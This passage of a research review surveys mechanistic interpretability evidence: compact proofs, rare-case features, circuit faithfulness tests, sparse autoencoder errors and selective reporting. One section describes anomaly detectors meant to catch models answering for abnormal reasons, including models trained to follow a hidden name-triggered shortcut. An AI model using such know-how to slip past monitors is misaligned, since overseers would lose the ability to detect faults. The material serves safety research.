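The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the total, explanation plus remaining surprise, to about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the negation of the top half. Stating this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because either a statement or its negation is always true.

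The circuit's designer built it to have this pattern, so it shows only that an explanation can be both short and exact. But under surprise accounting, if a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the best explanation may be a lookup table about as long as the list.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured a similar trade-off in trained networks. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They paid more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copied the number that got the most.

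Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove that a network's accuracy could not fall below a certain level. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. They measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic needed to carry it out, and a better understanding of the network allows a shorter proof. For example, they showed that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network that gets the relevant ones right must also get the others right.

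| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of how attention works | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for limiting error | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The short proof cannot rule out mistakes on the inputs beyond the 70.2%, but this does not mean that the explanation is wrong about the other 30%. A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most damaging values possible, and these worst-case errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention step separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. The strength of the guarantee depended on fit as well as length. Among proofs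 of similar length, it was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

These results partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott. The networks can be explained in one sentence and replaced by one line of ordinary code, as the compression argument predicts. They are also toy models, with a single layer and no neurons of the kind found in language models. Gross and colleagues say the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to score any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together, and cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025.

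The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume that parts of a network do not interact in any special way unless someone has pointed out that they do. ARC researchers wrote one for the same number-picking networks, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. Assuming no special interactions saves work, but an interaction that nobody noticed may matter in an edge case. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for such interactions.

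### Do rare cases have rules of their own?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that much of a model's complexity serves rare cases now has some experimental support. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, began with small networks that learned a mixture of 32 simple tasks, some common and some rare. In their theory, the usefulness of a feature is

u = π × λ

where π is how often its task appears and λ is how much the feature contributes to that task. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones, so features for rare tasks are the first to go. This happens even though the same network could learn any one of the tasks by itself.

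Small networks fail to learn rare tasks because updates from common tasks overwrite what they learn from one rare example before the next arrives. A larger network has room to learn the common tasks well. Those tasks then hardly change its weights, so it can build on each rare example. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples at once. The small networks learned the task briefly and then lost it, while the larger ones retained what they learned and added to it.

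Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch of training data to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and they also did better on examples held back from training, so they were not just memorising. The researchers did not test the largest models or much rarer tasks, and they accept that size may help in other ways.

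This supports the claim that a large model's extra size is partly used for rare cases. But the rare tasks in the language models followed short rules. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, which the models that learned it stored along a single direction in their activations. The other was addition that wraps around, as on a clock. If the 1,000 exceptions in the earlier example fell into ten groups, each with its own 200-bit rule, a complete description would take 2,200 bits instead of 30,200. But Huang and colleagues chose tasks that had rules, so their experiments cannot show how many of a commercial model's rare cases follow rules.

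The results also weaken the inference that if a model can be explained briefly, a smaller model would have been enough. A network may need to be large to learn many tasks at once from one stream of data, in which case its size is a poor guide to how long an explanation of any one task must be.

### Long explanations and narrow questions

The compression argument depends on the assumption that one person must hold the whole explanation in mind. The full 30,200 bits in the example come to less than four kilobytes, which is hard to memorise but easy to store. Engineers can study the 6502 chip one part at a time without keeping every transistor in mind. An explanation of a language model might similarly contain millions of entries, and a computer could find the few that apply to a given input. The person reading them would have to trust that the search had not missed any relevant entries.

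Nobody has produced such an explanation for a large model. ARC plans to find explanations automatically with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train networks. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay, the organisation's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less than 50-50. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

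An explanation can also be shorter if it answers only one question about the model. If only five of the 1,000 exceptions matter to that question, a complete answer takes 200 + 5 × 30 = 350 bits, although someone still has to find those five. This approach is further along than the hoped-for complete machine-readable explanation, because researchers have already described circuits for particular behaviours, though some of those circuits fail on unusual inputs. Narrowing the question helps less with many questions about safety, which are narrow in subject but cover every possible input. To establish that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, researchers would have to rule out even an exception that occurs once in a million queries.

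### Raising an alarm without listing the exceptions

Engineers might not need to describe the exceptions if they could tell when the known explanation had stopped applying. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI model predicts what the security cameras will show. In a trusted set of examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there, and researchers work out how the model arrives at that prediction. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, they check whether it does so for the normal reason. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect-looking fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, and the check should raise an alarm even if nobody had thought of that trick.

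In the numerical example, engineers would keep the 200-bit rule and flag the exceptions without recording any of them. Even a perfect detector would raise a million alarms a day, and one that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary inputs would add about ten million false alarms. Many of the real anomalies would be harmless, because a guard who protects the diamond in some new way also departs from the normal explanation.

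Researchers have built simple detectors from normal examples alone. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes one that takes a set of measurements x from inside the network and calculates how far they lie from normal:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average of the measurements on normal examples, and Σ describes how those measurements vary together. A large distance means the network's internal activity is unusual.

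In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors, including this kind, on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained others. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to spot the shortcut on harder questions with unfamiliar names. The researchers scored each detector by how often it would rank a random anomalous example above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5.

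The best detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other when it was also given the test questions without their labels. On the second model, average scores were below 0.8 on every task except arithmetic, and many were close to guessing. No detector worked on all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and tests.

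So engineers can sometimes flag exceptions without describing them, though not reliably. Most of these detectors looked only for statistically unusual activity and had no explanation of normal behaviour to compare it with. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes for a more ambitious version, but in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that it has mostly been set aside for now.

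ARC has made more progress on estimating how often rare failures happen, which does not require a list of them either. Running the model on random inputs and counting failures will almost never turn up one that occurs once in a billion queries. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports that methods using a model's internals gave better estimates than counting. ARC has since found an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, with less computation than sampling. This advantage holds on average across networks with random weights, which have not learned any rules or exceptions.

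## What do published explanations miss on unusual inputs?

If short explanations drop rare cases, a published circuit should fail on some inputs even when it does well on average. Researchers can check this by running the circuit in place of the full network and looking for inputs where their outputs differ. Most direct tests were done from 2022 to 2024, on models that were small or old even then. Later work has mainly raised doubts about how to score an explanation at all.

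### A circuit for choosing between two names

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million weights, picks the right name.

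Attention in GPT-2 small consists of 144 separate heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Each head moves information from some earlier words to the current one. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, three of which do the main work:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to turn later heads away from "John".
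3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more groups help detect the repetition, and another lowers the score of the right answer, perhaps to guard against overconfidence. The seventh group consists of backups. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because heads that normally do something else took over the copying.

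To score the circuit, they subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences, the full model's average gap was 3.56, and "Mary" scored higher in 99.3% of them. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output on sentences that had the same grammar but three different names, so that no name was repeated. The gap shrank by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

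That figure compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the full model had a gap of 3.5 on each of two sentences, a circuit with gaps of 7 and 0 would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues knew this kind of faithfulness was not enough. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they proposed, but its incompleteness was easier to show.

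They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap, because the full model had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked.

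The explanation did help predict a failure on unusual inputs. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the passage, so that both names appeared twice before the model had to choose. GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name on 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not cause this failure. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the heads were doing on them.

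The circuit also explains less of the task than the 99.3% might suggest, since that measure compares only the two names and ignores every other word. On average, the model gave the correct name only 49% of the total probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at about 80%, which is probably lower because it also counts wrong words other than the second name as errors. Wang and colleagues explained how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it outputs a name rather than another word.

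### The prompts on which circuits fail

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the sentences on which this circuit and two others did worst. One of the others completes descriptions of Python functions, known as docstrings, in a small four-layer model. The third is the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year.

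They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum of p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t)) over every token t

Here p(t) is the probability the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it. The divergence is zero when their predictions are identical. If the full model is certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

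For each test they ran the circuit on one sentence and filled the rest of the network with activations from a second. In the milder version of the test, the two sentences matched in the same ways as in the original data, so for the name task they had the same place and object but different names. The results for a million random pairs per circuit were:

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99.9% of pairs are below | Worst pair |
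|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The sentences on which the indirect-object circuit performs worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the model must then complete "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". Failures this bad are rare, but they happen on the task the circuit is supposed to explain.

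In a harsher version of the test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired any sentence with any other, and the indirect-object circuit's average divergence rose to 5.15. The circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. If so, the published explanation is incomplete, because nothing in it depends on the object. But the data contained only eight objects, and four of the ten worst pairs involved a basketball, so romance can explain at most some of the failures.

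The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs in the harsher test, its top answer matched the full model's. So Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a good average can hide bad edge cases, but it does not always do so. Comparing two-digit numbers may involve fewer special cases than completing a sentence about people.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 small was already far behind the best models in 2022. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times larger. They studied how it produces the correct letter on multiple-choice questions once it has determined the right answer, but did not try to explain how it determines that answer. When the model had to give a letter, a version with 7 billion weights scored 26%, about the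 same as guessing, while the 70-billion version scored 68%.

Lieberum and colleagues picked out 32 of the model's more than 5,000 attention heads and 13 of its 80 blocks of neurons that directly raised the score of the right letter. When they transplanted the activity of these 45 parts from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. Some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter beside the right answer and copy it.

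An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a list of numbers at the current word, called a query, with another list at each earlier word, called a key. For the correct letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues could compress these lists to three dimensions with no loss of performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions encoded an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and changed the format of the questions to find out:

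| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D | The compressed heads recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 in place of the letters | The full model did badly, and these heads did not seem to contribute |

The heads appear to use both a general feature for position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues described the heads in short pseudocode but warned that its labels were only roughly right. They would not trust it to predict how the heads behave on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

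Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study in AI Frontiers, writing that a slight change of format reduced the performance of the parts found, so other parts of the model must be involved. The first claim is fair for random letters, though two other changes of format made no difference. The second does not follow. A compressed description of certain heads did worse, and the missing information could lie in the dimensions of those heads that the compression discarded. The test with numbers doesn't help either side much, because Chinchilla itself could not do that version of the task.

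Their complaint about the effort is harder to answer. Nanda called the work "a many month manual slog" in a post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, but he was mildly encouraged because the standard techniques had worked on a large model and the messiness was probably no worse than in small ones.

AI agents might now do much of this work, but the indirect-object circuit is a poor test of whether they can, because an agent that has read about the circuit can describe it without running any experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an account of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5 that correctly describes the name mover and S-inhibition heads and refers to the published study, but wrongly credits the study to Anthropic.

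### Simplified heads on unfamiliar data

Researchers often compress a head's queries and keys to make the head easier to interpret, as the Chinchilla study did. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a compressed head still matches the original on unfamiliar data.

In one study, researchers trained small two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket. The model had to predict which type of bracket should close next. On nesting patterns from training, the researchers could reduce the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions, and the simplified model still made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, while the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the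 simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

When Friedman and colleagues instead forced the head to attend only to its single best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. A researcher relying on the simplified model would expect the real network to succeed in some cases where it fails, which is the worse mistake for safety.

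They saw a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code. The gap was largest when they simplified a head that seemed to help copy a word from earlier in the program. The simplified model's predictions of repeated words agreed with the original's 75% of the time on Java, and as little as 61% of the time on programming languages it had not seen. The gap was smaller for common keywords and spaces, which a model can often guess from the nearby text. They found no clear gap on deeply nested Java.

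One possible cause is that the researchers used familiar data to choose which dimensions to keep. A feature that rarely matters in that data accounts for little of its variation, so the compression drops it even if the network depends on it for other inputs. Including unusual data might help, but only for the kinds that someone has thought to include.

### How much does a sparse autoencoder leave out?

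Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also replace a network's activations with something simpler. Researchers can measure what this costs in four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
2. Run it again on the same text, but replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
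3. Subtract the first loss from the second to get the added loss.
4. Work out how much computation it would take to train a model that has the second, higher loss from the start.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE that had 16 million features. The SAE failed to reconstruct part of the activations, and without that part GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation.

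The same SAE looks excellent on an older measure, scoring 98.2%. This measure compares the loss the SAE adds with the loss added by setting the layer's activations to zero. For example, if the model's normal loss is 2, zeroing the layer raises it to 12, and the SAE raises it to 2.18, then the SAE has avoided 98.2% of the damage. But zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any replacement would score well, and developers may have to multiply the compute they use to lower the loss from 2.18 to 2.

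The 10% figure covers one layer of one 2023 model, and it does not mean that 90% of the features are wrong. It is an average over ordinary text, so it does not show which predictions got worse.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what SAEs leave out. They used hundreds of SAEs for open models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and split each activation into three parts:

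activation = SAE reconstruction + linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is the part of the SAE's error that they could predict by multiplying the original activation by a fixed matrix. It was about half of the total error. They think it includes features that the SAE has not yet learned, which a larger SAE might learn.

The nonlinear error is more worrying for anyone who hopes to explain a whole network with SAEs. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided that the number of features active at once stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this error, they got worse reconstructions and features that were harder to interpret. Yet the error still increased the model's loss in proportion to its own size. They reduced it somewhat by using the SAE outputs of earlier layers.

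The errors also occurred in predictable places. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so an SAE with a better average score may still fail where a smaller one did. This gives at least some support to Olah's concern about "unobservable dark matter" in networks.

If activations vary mostly along one direction, an SAE can also get a good average reconstruction score by rebuilding that direction and little else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore measures the error in all other directions separately, along with the added loss, in ten models of up to 70 billion weights.

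### Retesting a known mechanism

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method depends on a similar substitution. Researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons using a few active features at a time. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied this method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it, so Goodfire could compare the transcoder's features with a known mechanism.

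Its transcoder had 589,824 features and scored 59% for next-token accuracy, in line with Anthropic's own results. On the prompt about a war that began in 1711, the method found features that favour larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the match with the known neurons was only partial:

- The most influential feature for one of the answers promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 90, which is wrong.
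- Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a rule.
- A third, which ranked 14th of 137 for influence, favoured small numbers, the reverse of what the task needs.

Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", which suggests that it represents opposites more generally.

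The researchers selected features using a single prompt, then picked the clearest by hand. Combining many prompts might remove some of the oddities. It may also be that GPT-2 uses a collection of special cases and the original study made the mechanism look neater than it is. The comparison alone is not enough to tell, because the older account is also incomplete.

### Does the score depend on the test?

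In the adversarial tests, the indirect-object circuit's average divergence was 0.59 when the two sentences matched and 5.15 when they did not. The researchers kept the circuit the same and changed only what they put into the rest of the network.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices. They list six:

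- how finely to divide up the network;
- whether to ablate whole parts or only the connections between them;
- what to put in place of the original activations;
- whether to ablate at every word or only at some;
- whether to damage a working run or repair a broken one;
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it.

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads.

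These choices change what the circuit has to do. Setting other heads to zero also removes information that is the same in every sentence, which later layers may rely on. Using their average output keeps that information, so the circuit does not have to work out the grammar of the sentence. Taking their output from another sentence supplies specific, wrong information that the circuit must overcome. This last test is harsh, and a defender of the circuit could object that the network never processes such a mixture in normal use. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that if the explanation is right, the place and the object should not matter.

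A score of 87% therefore means little unless the researchers also state how they measured it, and scores from different methods are not comparable. This weakens the evidence both for and against a circuit, since proponents and critics can each shift the score in their favor by choosing how harsh an ablation to use.

### Can two incompatible explanations both pass?

Even with an agreed test, several explanations might get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

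A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that the two inputs are not both true. Or it could check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either case. Both methods always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits and found many different sets of neurons that could each do the whole task without error. A single circuit also allowed several consistent interpretations of what its neurons represent. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in more than one place in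 the network.

The results come from tiny networks and logical functions, where complete agreement is easier to reach than in a language model. They still challenge the hope that a network contains one true algorithm that researchers can find, because the field's usual tests cannot single it out even when researchers can check every possibility. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who want a unique explanation. They also consider a more practical view, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network.

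On that view, unusual inputs cause problems for explanations but also help researchers choose between them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so two rival explanations can agree on all of them. A language model has so many possible inputs that rivals which agree on every tested prompt may still disagree on an untested one. Researchers can choose between them by finding such a prompt and running it.

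## Are the published showcase results typical?

A circuit that passes its tests on one task does not show how often the method behind it works. Researchers publish their successes and tend to lead with a showcase result, chosen because it is clear or striking. Such a result can be accurate and still mislead readers if most attempts with the same method give unclear results. Casper, Hendrycks and Hiscott all suspect that this selection has made mechanistic interpretability look better than it is.

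### How selection gets in

Before publishing a result, researchers pick a task with a simple solution, a model small enough to analyze in detail, and prompts that the model handles well. They then describe a few of its thousands of neurons or features, illustrating each with a handful of texts, usually those that activate it most strongly. Any of these choices can be sensible, but Casper complained that the best-known papers did not explain how the tasks were chosen, so a reader cannot tell how many others the researchers tried and dropped.

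A researcher who has many features to choose from can find good examples by luck alone. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features for *Towards Monosemanticity*. Suppose that none of the features in an SAE of that size meant anything, but 1% looked interpretable by chance. The researcher would have about 164 to choose from, and an impressive figure needs perhaps a dozen. A stricter standard would not remove the problem. If only one meaningless feature in 10,000 met it, one or two features in this SAE would still qualify, as would about 3,000 in a network with 30 million features.

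If 60% of an SAE's features are meaningful, its best dozen may still look much like the best dozen from the useless SAE, so readers cannot tell from the paper's figure which kind they are looking at. They could tell from a random sample of 20 features. About 12 from the good SAE would make sense, while there is an 82% chance that none from the useless SAE would.

Casper worried mainly that if reviewers and readers reward the best examples, researchers will, over time, develop methods that produce excellent best examples. Safety work depends more on the average and worst cases. A method that explains 2% of neurons beautifully and the rest not at all will beat one that gives a rough but usable account of 70%, even though an engineer looking for a fault would prefer the second method.

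Casper objected to papers whose whole argument is a series of chosen examples, with no systematic test and no allowance for how many candidates the researchers looked through. He did not object to good illustrations as such, since they help readers build an intuition, and he admitted to having put the most favorable example possible in the first figure of a paper.

### Reading only the strongest activations

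Researchers usually try to find out what a neuron does by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the sentences that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer followed a different pattern in each collection. On questions from Quora, they all asked about the meaning of a song. On Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they were about characters taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

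To see how common this was, they collected the ten top-scoring sentences for randomly chosen neurons and for random directions in activation space. They mixed these with sets of ten random sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| A neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
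| A random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random choice | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Most of the patterns people saw were real. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, which is why the pattern changes from one collection to the next. The patterns reflect how BERT arranges sentences, but they are very weak evidence that a particular neuron stands for a particular concept, because random directions produce such patterns just as often. The 1% rate of lucky successes in the example of the 16,384 features was an assumption, and by this test, on this model, the rate would be 82%.

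Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, reasonably cite the study as one of a series of disappointments. They add that researchers often announce that a neuron or circuit has a single role before others find exceptions. Still, Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence of directions that track a word or idea across more than one dataset, and they recommend testing on several datasets, which takes little extra work.

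Olah's group generated its images for the curve detectors with a related technique called feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image's pixels step by step. The results can be striking, but Casper noted that typical images in OpenAI's public library were far harder to read than those on the cover of a well-known 2017 article. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the same complaint.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people predict the behavior of InceptionV1, the network in the original circuits articles. Participants saw reference images for one part of the network and then had to say which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic images they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary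 photographs that strongly activated the same part, intended as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

The more elaborate method therefore did worse than the simpler one, though it still conveyed real information. The study gives less support to the charge of cherry-picking. Borowski and colleagues compared parts of the network hand-picked as especially interpretable with parts chosen at random. Participants did only slightly better on the hand-picked parts, and the difference was not statistically significant for either kind of image. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also tested people only on new photographs that produced extremely high or low activations, so it could not show how well they would do on the wide range of intermediate activations.

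That middle range matters because a neuron can appear to have one meaning at its strongest activations but show several at weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, said their own earlier work had paid too much attention to the strongest examples. For their SAE study, they therefore split each feature's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the researchers scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

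This is much better evidence about the typical feature than a set of hand-picked examples. However, the study excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they never activated or did so on fewer than one example in a million, and what very rare features do might matter to anyone worried about edge cases. Weaker activations also fitted the proposed meanings less well than strong ones, and the study covered only a single-layer language model.

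### Would an untrained network look just as good?

Random sampling shows whether a method usually gives an interpretable result, but researchers need a random baseline to tell whether the result has anything to do with what the network learned. They get one by running the same analysis on an untrained network or a random direction.

The best-known early baseline came from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's answer. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a category and x is a pixel value. The gradient is large where a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Guided Backpropagation does the same calculation but sets negative values to zero while working back through the layers.

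Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not learn anything general from. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. Maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and the related Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the weights were randomised. With two other methods, people could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the answer.

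The maps could look convincing because they traced the object's outline. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no neural network, produced very similar pictures.

Some saliency maps passed this test, although Hendrycks and Hiscott write as if saliency maps in general had failed it. The randomisation test is also open to dispute, because its result depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on specially built images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the right label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation picked out the correct object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Saliency maps are also related to mechanistic interpretability but not part of it, since they highlight parts of the input and do not show what any internal part of the network computes.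 Their failures show the risk of judging explanations by eye, but are only indirect evidence against research on circuits.

SAEs are much more central to the field. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, another language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then tried to use it to tell correctly marked examples of the feature from incorrect ones.

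In many settings, the random copies scored close to the trained models, although they should score badly if SAE features reflect what a model has learned. The gap narrowed as model size increased. Scores fell to about the level of guessing only in a control where each word's representation changed randomly every time the word appeared.

The features help explain this. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical equipment or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to explain and predict, so it gets a high score, but a network with random weights can produce it just by passing on which word it received. In the trained model, one feature responded to a range of phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider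 range of words, while those in random copies mostly responded to one or a few.

They conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The SAE again found many single-word features, but the researchers could not interpret most of the others. Their published features were therefore not just products of the method, although the same scores would be weaker evidence in a larger model.

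Since then the field has gained shared benchmarks, such as SAEBench, which run different SAEs through the same tests. This makes it harder for researchers to choose a test that flatters their own method. But the benchmarks don't help if an SAE can do well on them without finding the right features, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that it can. The paper compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or could move only a limited distance from them.

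| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random or restricted parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

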